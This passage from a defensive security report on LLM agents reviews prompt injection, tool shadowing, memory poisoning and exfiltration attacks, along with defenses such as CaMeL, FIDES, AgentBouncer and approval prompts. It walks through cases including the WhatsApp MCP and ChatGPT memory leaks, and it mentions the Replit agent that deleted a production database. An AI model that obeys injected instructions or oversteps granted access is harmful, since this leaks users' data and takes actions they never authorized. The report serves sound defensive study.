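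|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. FIDES did worst in travel, where the rules let many tools act on untrusted data but GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. The stronger o1 model completed 68% of the travel tasks, so the loss in completed tasks should shrink somewhat as models improve.

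The perfect security score depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come from a field they had overlooked. In a real company, someone has to label every field of every tool without knowing where the attacks will come from.

FIDES covers much the same categories as CaMeL. It is particularly strong against exfiltration, because it can block a leak without detecting the injection. But it checks only tool calls by default, so the operator has to extend the checks to the agent's replies to stop a leak like EchoLeak. An attacker may also learn a little by observing which tools the agent calls.

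The labels could also protect memory if the host keeps them when it saves an entry. They do little against denial of service, since an agent that searches the same mailbox a thousand times breaks neither rule. The design again does not cover tool shadowing, because it assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

### False data in a permitted action

Neither design can verify that data is true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarizes three emails and sends the summary to a coworker. One of the emails contains an instruction that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The planner chose the right tools and recipient, so the call satisfies the rules, and the coworker receives nothing useful. The operator could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside mail.

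False data can also decide which of the planned steps the agent takes. For example, a quarantined model may read an invoice and answer only whether to pay it. Limiting the answer to yes or no keeps hostile instructions away from the planner, but if the invoice contains a false claim that a mismatch has been settled, the model can wrongly answer "yes" and the agent will then pay.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are especially exposed to this because their plans need so many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan for such agents, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. For example, a plan may include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can then lead the agent to click it and open the attacker's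 site.

Foerster and colleagues tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm the first model's reading of the screenshot. But they also designed attacks that exploit weaknesses in both. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that can view the screen before each step.

In some tasks, the user deliberately lets data determine the agent's actions. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a run in which CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which let whoever wrote the file choose among them. Four independently built systems have had trouble with the same few cases, which suggests that this is a general limit of tracking data rather than a bug in CaMeL. The remaining options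 are to check the data against an independent source, such as comparing an invoice with the original order, or to ask a person.

### Sandboxes and system calls

Fixed plans and labels also depend on the tools working as intended. They can't stop a local server whose code steals files, because the theft happens inside a tool call that was reasonable for the planner to make. A sandbox can prevent this theft by limiting which files, programs and network addresses the code can reach.

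A program must make a system call to the operating system to read a file, start another program or open a connection. Some sandboxes check these calls against a fixed list. This suits a tool with one narrow job, but a coding agent may legitimately need to install software in one task and only edit a single document in the next.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) replaces part of the fixed list with a language model. It holds each system call while it decides whether to allow the action. It first looks for a match among 60 general permissions and its earlier decisions in the same task. If it finds none, a language model called the arbiter judges whether the action is safe and whether the task needs it. The arbiter blocks anything clearly unsafe, and it requires more confidence that an action is safe when the action seems less necessary. A separate component sends web requests through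 the same process, so the arbiter can see where data is going and what it contains.

The researchers combined 85 attack goals with four ways of delivering them: hostile text in the task description, a malicious tool, a planted script, and a code repository that triggers the attack when the agent runs its tests. They tested each defense on the resulting 340 attacks and on 85 benign programming tasks.

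| Defense | What it checks | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.4% | 71.5% | None |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, with fixed rules | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The first prompt | 84.1% | 75.3% | Not measured |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Tool calls, with a model | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
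| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

AgentBouncer shows no measurable loss on the 85 benign tasks, since a gap of a few percentage points amounts to only a few tasks. LlamaGuard-Tool stopped almost as many attacks, but mainly by making the agent useless.

AgentBouncer outperforms AgentSentinel partly because it acts earlier. One malicious tool checked a code change as described but also deleted a system file. AgentSentinel flagged the deletion as harmful and stopped the program, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

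Joos and Pradel also ran AgentBouncer without the arbiter, blocking everything outside the 60 permissions. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2% of honest tasks, even though the arbiter had handled an average of only 7.8 of about 28,000 decisions per task. Using the arbiter raised the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and added about a third of a cent to the cost.

Most of the attacks that got through used actions that don't look harmful by themselves, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The arbiter also can't see what a program writes to a file. It reads the user's task and the agent's explanation of each call, so an attacker might influence it through injected text in either one. The test attacks came from a fixed set, so they don't show how well the arbiter would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

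System-call checks defend well against privilege escalation through extension code and against tampering with local files and settings. They can also limit the damage from a malicious look-alike tool that runs on the user's machine. They don't help against harm in a remote service, such as a change to a shared calendar or to memory that a provider stores.

Sandboxes are also weak against exfiltration through a permitted service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox allows email, an injected agent can still send private data in a plausible message. Cross-tool shadowing gets past a sandbox in the same way. Joos and Pradel leave unnecessary model calls out of scope, so the user still needs a budget to limit the bill.

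### What a person can approve

A person can notice things that no label records, for instance that a supplier has never asked for payment to a foreign account before. But they can judge only what the host shows them. A useful approval request for an email would show the full recipient address, the text, any attachments and where each of these came from.

The host should build the approval request from the tool call itself, because an injected agent may describe a harmful call in harmless words. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that attackers may manipulate what the person sees. They suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data, but leave the design of such a screen to future work.

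Even a clear request can fail if the person has stopped reading, which may be why so few participants in Anthropic's study refused the dangerous command. People predictably stop reading after a long series of harmless requests. Someone who approves 40 calls a week sees about 2,000 a year, and if one of them is hostile, approving everything is right 99.95% of the time. Reading every request carefully takes hours and almost never changes the outcome.

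On a benchmark of simple browser tasks, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action asked for it about three times on average to post a comment or vote on a GitLab page. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that asks only when a tool call would break a rule about labels. It never asked on these tasks because it could complete them without reading untrusted text.

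On AgentDojo's more varied tasks, an ordinary agent running on o3-mini needed 48.2 approvals in total for the tasks it completed. Checking labels first reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed roughly half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8) and completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 75.7% for FIDES.

The researchers simulated these approvals and assumed that a person would stop every attack, so the study shows only how many requests labels can avoid. People would probably answer the remaining requests more carefully, but the study didn't test this.

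Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once and the agent can then carry out all ten. This saves nine approval requests, but a user who misses a hostile instruction in the email authorizes it along with the rest.

### Asking only about irreversible actions

If users' attention is limited, the host should save it for actions that nobody can undo. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a system that runs agents and asks for confirmation before such actions, including deleting, overwriting, sending and publishing. Anthropic found that most agent actions are reversible, so a host that asks only about the rest should interrupt far less often than one that asks about every action. Fixing an occasional meeting booked on the wrong day is probably less work for the user than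 approving every calendar change.

Some actions are reversible in theory but not in practice. A user can delete a private note from a shared calendar entry, but someone may already have read it. Any action that lets outsiders see data should therefore count as irreversible. So should a change that switches off approval, because every later action could then run without it.

Requiring confirmation only for irreversible actions also depends on someone noticing the reversible mistakes in time to undo them. If an attacker changes a figure in a spreadsheet, the backup may expire before anyone finds the error. Regular snapshots and a short daily summary of changes would help without interrupting the user at each step.

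Requiring the user to approve irreversible actions can stop a visible payment, message or deletion, whether an injection, a shadowed tool or an ordinary model error caused it. It is the only mitigation in this section that directly helps with cross-tool shadowing, as long as the user sees the real recipient. It does little against hidden code inside an approved tool, a biased recommendation that the user follows, or data leaked through a series of harmless-looking links. It is also a poor defense against denial of service, because each call in a loop looks minor on its own and the approval requests take up the user's time.

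### What logs allow after an attack

Logging does not prevent attacks, but without a log the user may never learn which call did the damage, what data it exposed or which credentials to revoke. Agentao records structured events and lets the host replay a session to find the decision that went wrong. Such records can help with all six categories, though a log of tool calls alone will miss some attacks.

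*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two records of 4,047 agent sessions, one containing the conversation and tool definitions and the other containing the system calls. A server that secretly copies credentials may leave no sign in the conversation, while a misleading tool description may leave none in the system calls. The paper found that each record revealed kinds of attack that the other missed, and that detectors generally worked best with both.

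Even with both records, an attack is unlikely to stand out to an investigator. On the system-call measures most useful for telling attacks apart, the typical malicious session looked the same as the typical harmless one, and differences appeared only in the most extreme tenth of sessions. Detailed logs also contain private data that an attacker may want to steal or alter, so the host should keep them where the agent can't read or change them.

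## How the six categories overlap in practice

An incident reconstructed from such logs usually fits several of the six categories. If an email makes an agent forward a private thread to a stranger, that single attack is both an injection and an exfiltration, because "injection" describes how the attacker influenced the agent and "exfiltration" describes what the victim lost.

### Ways in and outcomes

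Tool shadowing and injection mainly give an attacker a way to influence the agent, and neither does damage until the agent acts. For example, a tool description may lead the model to direct all mail to the attacker's address, but this causes no harm if the user never sends any mail.

Exfiltration, privilege escalation and denial of service are mainly outcomes. An investigator who knows that an agent leaked a file still doesn't know from that alone whether the cause was an email, a tool description or a server's own code. The distinction between outcome and cause affects the choice of mitigation. A filter on incoming mail can catch a malicious email but not a malicious tool description, while a mail server that refuses to send to unfamiliar recipients stops the leak in both cases.

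State corruption is both an outcome of an attack and a way in for further attacks, because agents reread stored content. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) expresses this as *p* = Access(*P*), where *P* is everything that outlasts a session, such as memories, files and databases, and *p* is the part the system reads back into the model's context at a given step. A false note in *P* is an outcome because the record is wrong, but it becomes a way in only when it reaches *p*. A corrupted customer database that no agent reads harms the company but gives the attacker no further influence.

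Gadgil and Sunku (2026), in *Bad Memory*, separately tested whether hostile content gets saved to memory and whether agents act on it once it is there, using Claude Code and Codex with four models. Outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite its own memory files, but hostile instructions already in those files could take effect in current and later sessions. Torres and colleagues found a far higher save rate, probably because their simulated assistants routinely saved incoming messages, while a coding agent has to decide to edit a file. An operator therefore needs to test both saving and later use, as *MemHarmBench* (2026) does by recording exposure, retention and later use separately.

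### Cases that fit badly

Privilege escalation is often a step towards something else. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. The paper uses "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking, unlike this report. But even in this report's sense, attackers seldom want authority for its own sake. In Goel's example of the development agent, the attacker borrowed a release job's credentials to deploy code.

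The outcome of one attack can also enable another. A 2024 demonstration called Morris II made email assistants copy hostile text into outgoing mail, where other people's assistants read it. Brodt and colleagues note that an attacker who gets an agent to run code may start an ordinary malware attack from there. Even denial of service can enable a further attack, since an agent whose ordinary tool keeps failing may switch to an administrator's tool.

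When an agent calls a look-alike tool on an attacker's server, that call can both give the attacker access and send them data. The unofficial Postmark server did not need shadowing or injection to copy attackers on every message.

Some harms match none of the outcome categories. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) separates an injection into delivery, persistence, payload and return channel. One of its examples is a malware sample containing text meant to make an AI system classify the malware as harmless. This attack has no return channel because the attacker wants the system to make a wrong decision, not to send back data. A biased recommendation about job applicants is the same kind of harm.

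The boundary of state corruption is unclear too. Brodt and colleagues count EchoLeak as persistent because the hostile email stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. EchoLeak is not state corruption under this report's definition, since the mailbox stored the email as it should and the attacker altered nothing already in it.

These exceptions are common. Of the 36 incidents and studies that Brodt and colleagues examined, from February 2023 to January 2026, at least 21 covered four or more of the seven stages. (Their introduction gives 15, but their table of incidents supports the higher number.) They chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, so the typical attack may be simpler. Still, sorting whole incidents into ways in and outcomes won't work, so the distinction is more useful for sorting the stages within an incident.

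### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes two experiments with an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server. In the experiment published on April 7, 2025, the user had also installed a server that the attacker controlled. The table divides this experiment into stages.

| Stage | What happens | Category | What would have ended the attack here |
|---|---|---|---|
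| Installation | The user approves a harmless tool from the attacker's server | None yet | Not connecting an unknown server alongside a private account |
| Second launch | The server replaces the tool's description | Change after approval | Comparing the definition with the approved one |
| Loading | The model reads the new description together with the WhatsApp tools | Tool shadowing | Keeping the two servers in separate contexts |
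| Sending | The agent changes the recipient of the user's message and adds earlier chats | Privilege escalation | Requiring the recipient to match the user's request |
| Approval | The host shows an unfamiliar phone number and only part of the message | None, but a mitigation fails | Showing the whole message and warning about the number |
| Delivery | The attacker receives the chats | Exfiltration | Nothing |

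As in Li and Gao's email attack, the agent never had to call the attacker's tool. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the malicious server would therefore not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the attacker was the recipient.

Privilege escalation is the most debatable label in the table. The agent used only the permissions the user had granted, which were to read chats and send messages. But the user had asked for one message to one person, so the agent used more of that authority than the task required.

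The strict data-flow rule discussed earlier, which limits who may read the data, would have blocked the message. The version with exceptions for trusted decisions probably would not have, because it treats tool descriptions as trusted.

Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment without a malicious server. The attacker only sent the user a WhatsApp message, an injection that the agent read when it listed recent chats. The agent then misused the same sending tool, but leaked only the user's contacts, not the chats.

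The researchers found the injection somewhat harder because the text from the tool description did not work in a message until they adapted it. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. MCPTox found the same problem in the other direction.

Checking the definition for changes would have stopped the malicious server's attack but not the hostile message. Checking the recipient would have stopped both. The demonstration includes no success rates, so it shows that both attacks were possible but not how reliable either was.

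### A saved memory that leaked later conversations

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that OpenAI repaired in September 2024. The attack had four stages:

1. The user had ChatGPT read an untrusted web page or document, and the model followed an instruction in it (injection).
2. ChatGPT saved a hostile instruction to its long-term memory (state corruption, as an outcome).
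3. Each new chat loaded that memory into the context (state corruption, as a way in).
4. ChatGPT leaked the conversation through the web address of an image, as Copilot did in EchoLeak (exfiltration).

After the user opened the page once, every later conversation leaked. If the host had asked before saving a memory based on a web page, an attentive user could have stopped the attack at the second stage. A temporary chat, which doesn't use memory, would have avoided the third stage. A check on image addresses would have blocked the fourth stage. OpenAI had added one to the web version in December 2023, but the macOS app came out the following year without it.

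The reports to OpenAI show how much a label can matter. In May 2024, the researcher reported that a website could plant false memories, and the ticket was closed as a model safety issue rather than a security concern. In June, the researcher demonstrated the whole chain, including the data leak, and OpenAI fixed it in version 1.2024.247. The planted memory was already a way into every future chat in May, but anyone who looked only at outcomes would have seen little wrong because no data had leaked yet.

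The fix targeted only the last stage of the attack. According to Embrace The Red, websites could still write to ChatGPT's memory, and the address check still let some information through.

A year later, Radware's *ZombieAgent* described another attack with the same stages. An instruction from a shared file entered ChatGPT's memory and caused data leaks in new chats. Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. The researchers also used the memory to alter a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. No limit on outgoing data could have prevented that harm, because it didn't depend on sending data out.

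### One primary class for each attack

Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources in *Agents of Chaos*. Even when an attack fit several categories, they gave it exactly one primary class, based on the mechanism that makes it work. In separate fields, they recorded the attacker's objective, the resulting impact, where the attack enters, what activates it and which of the agent's abilities it abuses.

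Their unit is a distinct kind of attack, not an incident. The same injection delivered by email and by web page can count once. Two attacks delivered in the same file count separately if one relies on the model following text and the other on the computer running code. A different objective or impact doesn't by itself create a new entry. The result was 284 attacks in eight classes:

| Class | Attacks | Sources | What puts an attack in the class |
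|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 | The agent mistakes data for instructions |
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 | 21 | The attacker manipulates a tool's description or interface |
| Memory and retrieval poisoning | 34 | 21 | The attack can't work without poisoned stored content |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 | 12 | The attack depends on one agent influencing another |
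| Backdoors | 19 | 14 | A trigger activates something planted earlier |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 | 10 | The attack exploits how the agent runs code or operates a computer |
| Agent skills and supply chain | 51 | 17 | A reusable skill, package or dependency carries the attack |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 | 4 | The attacker alters the agent's goals, task state or planning |

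Exfiltration, privilege escalation and denial of service are not among the classes because they belong in the objective and impact fields. This fits the distinction between ways into a system and outcomes, but it isn't independent evidence for it, because the researchers had decided to classify by cause. The counts also reflect what people have published, not how often attacks happen.

Under these rules, the WhatsApp attack through a malicious server would probably be classified as a tool attack and the one through a message as an injection, with data theft as the objective of both. The ChatGPT case would probably be classified as memory poisoning, because the later leaks couldn't happen without the saved instruction. The web page where that attack began would appear only in the other fields.

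Those fields also show when an attack takes effect. The most common of the published pairs were:

| Where the attack enters | What activates it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description or parameter list | The agent selects or calls a tool | 33 |
| External content | The agent processes it immediately | 28 |
| Skill package or file | The agent runs or builds the code | 22 |
| Tool output or resource | The agent processes it immediately | 18 |
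| Message from another agent | The message spreads between agents | 16 |
| Prompt or context | The agent processes it immediately | 14 |
| Model weights, adapter or template | A trigger matches | 13 |
| Skill package or file | Someone installs, loads or updates it | 11 |
| Memory write | The agent recalls the memory | 10 |

A test that ends once the agent has read the hostile text can catch attacks that work immediately but will miss most others. Of the 34 memory attacks, 31 took effect only on retrieval or recall. Some of these patterns follow from the definitions. All 19 backdoors activate on a trigger, for example, because the class includes only attacks that have one.

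### What the coders' agreement leaves out

Two coders classified the attacks independently before anyone resolved their differences. They chose the same primary class for 125 (78.6%) of the 159 records that both had identified and classified. Kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75, which is good for eight classes with blurred boundaries.

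The 78.6% agreement covers only records that both coders had found, so it leaves out their frequent disagreements about what counted as one attack. One coder listed 280 attacks and the other 251, for a total of 367 different entries, of which only 164 (45%) matched. Counting every unmatched entry as a disagreement would lower agreement to 34% (125 of 367), but that would be too harsh, because some mismatches may reflect one coder splitting an attack that the other kept whole. Still, the total of 284 depends heavily on how the team later settled such differences.

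The main agreement figures also don't cover objective, impact, entry point or activation, so they don't show that two people would separate causes from outcomes in the same way. Agreement doesn't show that the classes are the right ones either, because coders who follow the same rules can agree on a poorly drawn boundary.

In one documented case, a backdoor took effect when the agent used a tool, and one coder called it a tool attack while the other called it a backdoor. The team chose backdoor because the planted trigger caused the harm, and the tool was only where the trigger took effect. The first coder had classified the attack by where the harm appeared, an easy mistake to make when reading a log of tool calls.

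### Recording three things and counting once

An organization that tracks its own incidents can avoid most of these problems by recording three things separately:

- **Entry:** where the attacker's text or code first reached the agent.
- **Authority used:** whose permissions the harmful step relied on, and whether the task needed them.
- **Outcome:** what the victim lost, or what is now wrong.

It should then count the incident once, however many categories appear in the record. Applied to cases from this report, the rule gives:

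| Incident | Entry | Authority used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, malicious server | A changed tool description | The user's access to chats and sending | Chats leaked |
| WhatsApp, hostile message | A message from outside | The user's access to chats and sending | Contacts leaked |
| ChatGPT memory | A web page or document | ChatGPT's ability to save memories and display images | A poisoned memory and leaked conversations |
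| Ben's salary question | An ordinary question | A company-wide token, broader than Ben's own rights | A salary disclosed |
| Replit's deleted database | No attacker | Production credentials that the task didn't need | Records deleted, then restored |

Privilege escalation appears in the middle column as a gap between the authority used and the authority needed. State corruption can appear under outcome and, if the agent later reads the stored content, as a further entry in the same record. Accidents can also be recorded this way, and a wrong decision can go under outcome even though none of the six categories covers it.

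Security teams have long recorded incidents this way. VERIS, a format Verizon developed for this purpose, has separate fields for who acted, what they did, which asset they affected and how, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *VERIS Methodology*. Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* notes that one incident often involves several actions. An older definition still helps in deciding which attacks belong together. A post on the Security Basics mailing list, citing Howard's 1997 dissertation, defines an incident as a group of attacks distinguishable from others by their attackers, methods, objectives, sites and timing. By that definition, a hundred conversations leaked through one poisoned memory are a single incident.

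When an attack on one company leads to an attack on its customer, each victim has its own losses and its own weak point. Verizon's *This Framework Ain't Big Enough for the Both of Us* uses two linked entries for such cases, an approach that would also suit an email worm. Records can also lose the order of events. Verizon was still considering adding the sequence of steps to VERIS when it released version 1.3.2. For agents, the record should include the time of each step, because weeks can pass between saving a memory and acting on it.

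Suppose a company has ten incidents in a year, all of which leak data. Six are simple injections, two start with tool shadowing, and two are injections that first poison the agent's memory. Counting every label gives eight injections, two cases of shadowing, two of state corruption and ten of exfiltration, or 22 in all. Exfiltration would then make up only 45% of the labels, even though every incident ended in a leak. Counting each incident once, by how the attacker got in, gives eight injections and two cases of shadowing.

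Other lists count by technique. Ferrag and colleagues catalog more than thirty techniques. Shen and colleagues list 38 threats, and by their definitions the WhatsApp attack through a malicious server involves at least four: a poisoned description, a change after approval, a misleading approval request and data theft through a tool. They also map their threats to two lists of ten risks from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and injection through outside data appears under four of those risks. Even *SoK* (2026), which has the narrower aim of sorting injection techniques, leaves delivery, lifecycle and the attacker's goal out of its classes.

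Such lists work well as checklists because developers can use them to see whether anything addresses each technique, but they are a poor basis for measuring protection. Shen and colleagues compared five security tools with their list and concluded that together the tools covered at most 18 of the 38 threats, though only ten different threats appear in their table. Even covering 18 would not mean the tools stop 47% of attacks. None of the five covered injection through outside data, which was the entry point in eight of the ten incidents above.

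## Rating how likely and how harmful each category is

An operator who has counted past incidents still has to decide which risk to deal with first, and the worst one may not have happened yet. To decide, many organizations use a risk matrix, which is a table with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other, and a rating in each cell.

### How a risk matrix works

Each axis consists of a few ordered bands, typically three to eight according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. Someone assigns a rating to every cell in advance. To rate a risk, the user picks a band on each axis and reads off the cell. A small matrix might look like this:

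| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Unlikely** | Low | Low | Medium |

This matrix gives a medium rating to both likely but minor attacks and unlikely but severe ones. An injection that moves a meeting to the wrong day could therefore get the same rating as one that empties a bank account.

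The bands can be words or ranges of numbers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the five likelihood bands in the UK's National Risk Register, which start below 0.2% and end above 25%. Each band covers chances about five times as high as the last, but readers who see only the labels 1 to 5 can easily assume equal steps. In two experiments with 2,699 people in total, labels that grew at the same rate as the chances (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) improved understanding. The matrices were not always better than a short paragraph of text.

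### Cox's criticisms

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that risk matrices have problems beyond their labels. A typical matrix can correctly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10%. Very different risks often end up in the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

Suppose a company uses only two bands each for likelihood and harm, divided at a 50% yearly chance and a $500,000 loss. It rates a risk as low if both values are in the lower band and medium if only one is.

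| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss | Rating | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | $450,000 | Low | $202,500 |
| B | 10% | $800,000 | Medium | $80,000 |

The company would deal with B first, although A costs it more than twice as much on average.

This can happen systematically when the more harmful risks are also the less likely ones. In both rows, the chance in percent and the loss in tens of thousands of dollars add up to 90. If that were true of all the company's risks, every low risk would have an expected loss of at least $200,000 and every medium risk would have a smaller one. Choosing between a low and a medium risk by rating would always give the wrong answer, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless". The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that this pattern is common, since many situations combine frequent small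 problems with rare large ones. The same is probably true of agents.

Many organizations also number the bands and multiply each risk's likelihood number by its severity number. But the numbers only rank the bands and don't measure how far apart they are. With bands numbered 1 to 5, a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and one with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. Renumbering the same bands 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 changes the scores to 16 and 8, which reverses the order of the two risks even though the risks themselves haven't changed.

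Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example based on an American military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour would get a medium rating, and a leak of ten pounds once a week would get a high one. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Krisper would abandon risk matrices and estimate ranges of actual values instead.

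### Why people still use them

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much rarer, a pattern that can make risk matrices misleading. The low band contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, but every infection rated medium was a greater risk than every one rated low. The researchers found a lower-rated risk that exceeded a higher-rated one only after adding invented data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones.

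They conclude that a matrix is useful for starting and focusing a discussion about priorities but shouldn't be used to set them. This seems a reasonable compromise for agents, because Krisper's alternative needs numbers, and few good ones exist. Filling in a matrix can get the person who runs the mail server and the person who pays the model bill to explain why they disagree. A matrix works better for one deployment, whose tools and data they know, than for a whole category of attack.

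### STRIDE and DREAD ratings for MCP

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, rated 57 threats to MCP systems using two methods developed at Microsoft. STRIDE sorts threats into six types: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (acting without leaving reliable evidence), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. DREAD then gives each threat five scores of up to 10:

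- **Damage** is how much harm the attack does. Disclosing information scores 5, and destroying data or making a system unavailable scores 10.
- **Reproducibility** is how easily the attack can be repeated.
- **Exploitability** is how little skill the attacker needs, from 2.5 for advanced programming skills to 10 for a web browser.
- **Affected users** ranges from 0 for nobody to 10 for everyone.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can find the weakness. A publicly known threat scores 8.

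The total is out of 50. Scores from 25 to 39 count as high, and those from 40 as critical. These are the results for eight of the threats:

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Command injection | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 47.5 |
| Denial of service | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 42.5 |
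| Confused deputy | 10 | 5 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 28.5 |
| Server spoofing | 9 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 26.5 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Tool shadowing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 21 |

Command injection here is an ordinary software flaw in which a server passes unchecked input to the computer's command line. In server spoofing, a fake server imitates a real one, and "tool shadowing" covers only look-alike tools.

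### Are these orderings credible?

Rating command injection above denial of service is easy to defend because someone who can run commands on a server can usually also shut it down. Command injection also scores at least as high on all five scales, so the order doesn't depend on adding ranks.

Denial of service likewise scores at least as high as data leakage on every scale, but some of data leakage's scores seem too low. It gets 2.5 for exploitability, which means that an attack takes advanced skills, but EchoLeak needed only an email, and agents sometimes leak data without an attacker. It gets 6 for affected users, which means a few users, but a leaked customer database can affect everyone in it. If exploitability and affected users were both 10, and discoverability were 8 because such leaks are publicly known, data leakage would score 43, more than denial of service.

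The right order also depends on the deployment. For an agent that dispatches ambulances, an outage may well be worse than a leak. For one that manages a person's mail, an hour's outage is a nuisance, but leaking a medical letter can't be undone. DREAD has no score for whether the damage is reversible.

Data leakage's two-point lead over server spoofing means very little, because it depends on how the factors are weighted. Data leakage scores higher for damage and discoverability but lower for affected users. Counting affected users twice would put server spoofing ahead, 36.5 to 34.5.

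Some of the scores are also inconsistent with one another. Data leakage and data exfiltration are nearly the same threat, yet they get 10 and 5 for damage. A separate entry for exhausting a tool's resources has the same first four scores as denial of service but gets 0 instead of 10 for discoverability, which lowers its rating from critical to high. Tool shadowing also gets 0 for discoverability, although Invariant Labs had described it publicly in 2025. If it got the 8 that the scale assigns to known threats, its total would be 29, just above data leakage's.

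Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is subjective, and they based part of it on an existing list of 25 MCP vulnerabilities. They also give each threat a single score, 46.5 for tool poisoning, although the results of their own tool-poisoning experiments varied between host applications. In November 2025 they tried four attacks on seven hosts, most of them running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The host or model prevented the attack in 16 of the 28 combinations and partly prevented it in 7. The attack succeeded in the other 5, four of which were in Cursor.

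### Several categories in one test setup

Measured success rates avoid some of this guesswork. *MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 attacks, with 15 attempts per attack, on three hosts: Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI host with GPT-4.1, and Cursor 2.3.29 with its default settings. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the results for these hosts are for models that are at least a year old. The results also predate the July 2026 revision of MCP.

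The benchmark groups attacks by the part of the system they target. This table instead shows the closest test for each of the six categories:

| Category | What the researchers tested | Claude Desktop | OpenAI | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool shadowing | A second tool that alters a trusted tool's result | 20% | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| Tool shadowing (look-alike) | A tool with almost the same name as a trusted one | 100% | 100% | 100% |
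| Injection | Instructions in a text file | 33.3% | 0% | 26.7% |
| Exfiltration | A tool that asks for a list of all tools | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Privilege escalation | Acting outside a sandbox | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Denial of service | A faulty configuration update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| State corruption | Settings that have become insecure | 100% | 100% | 100% |

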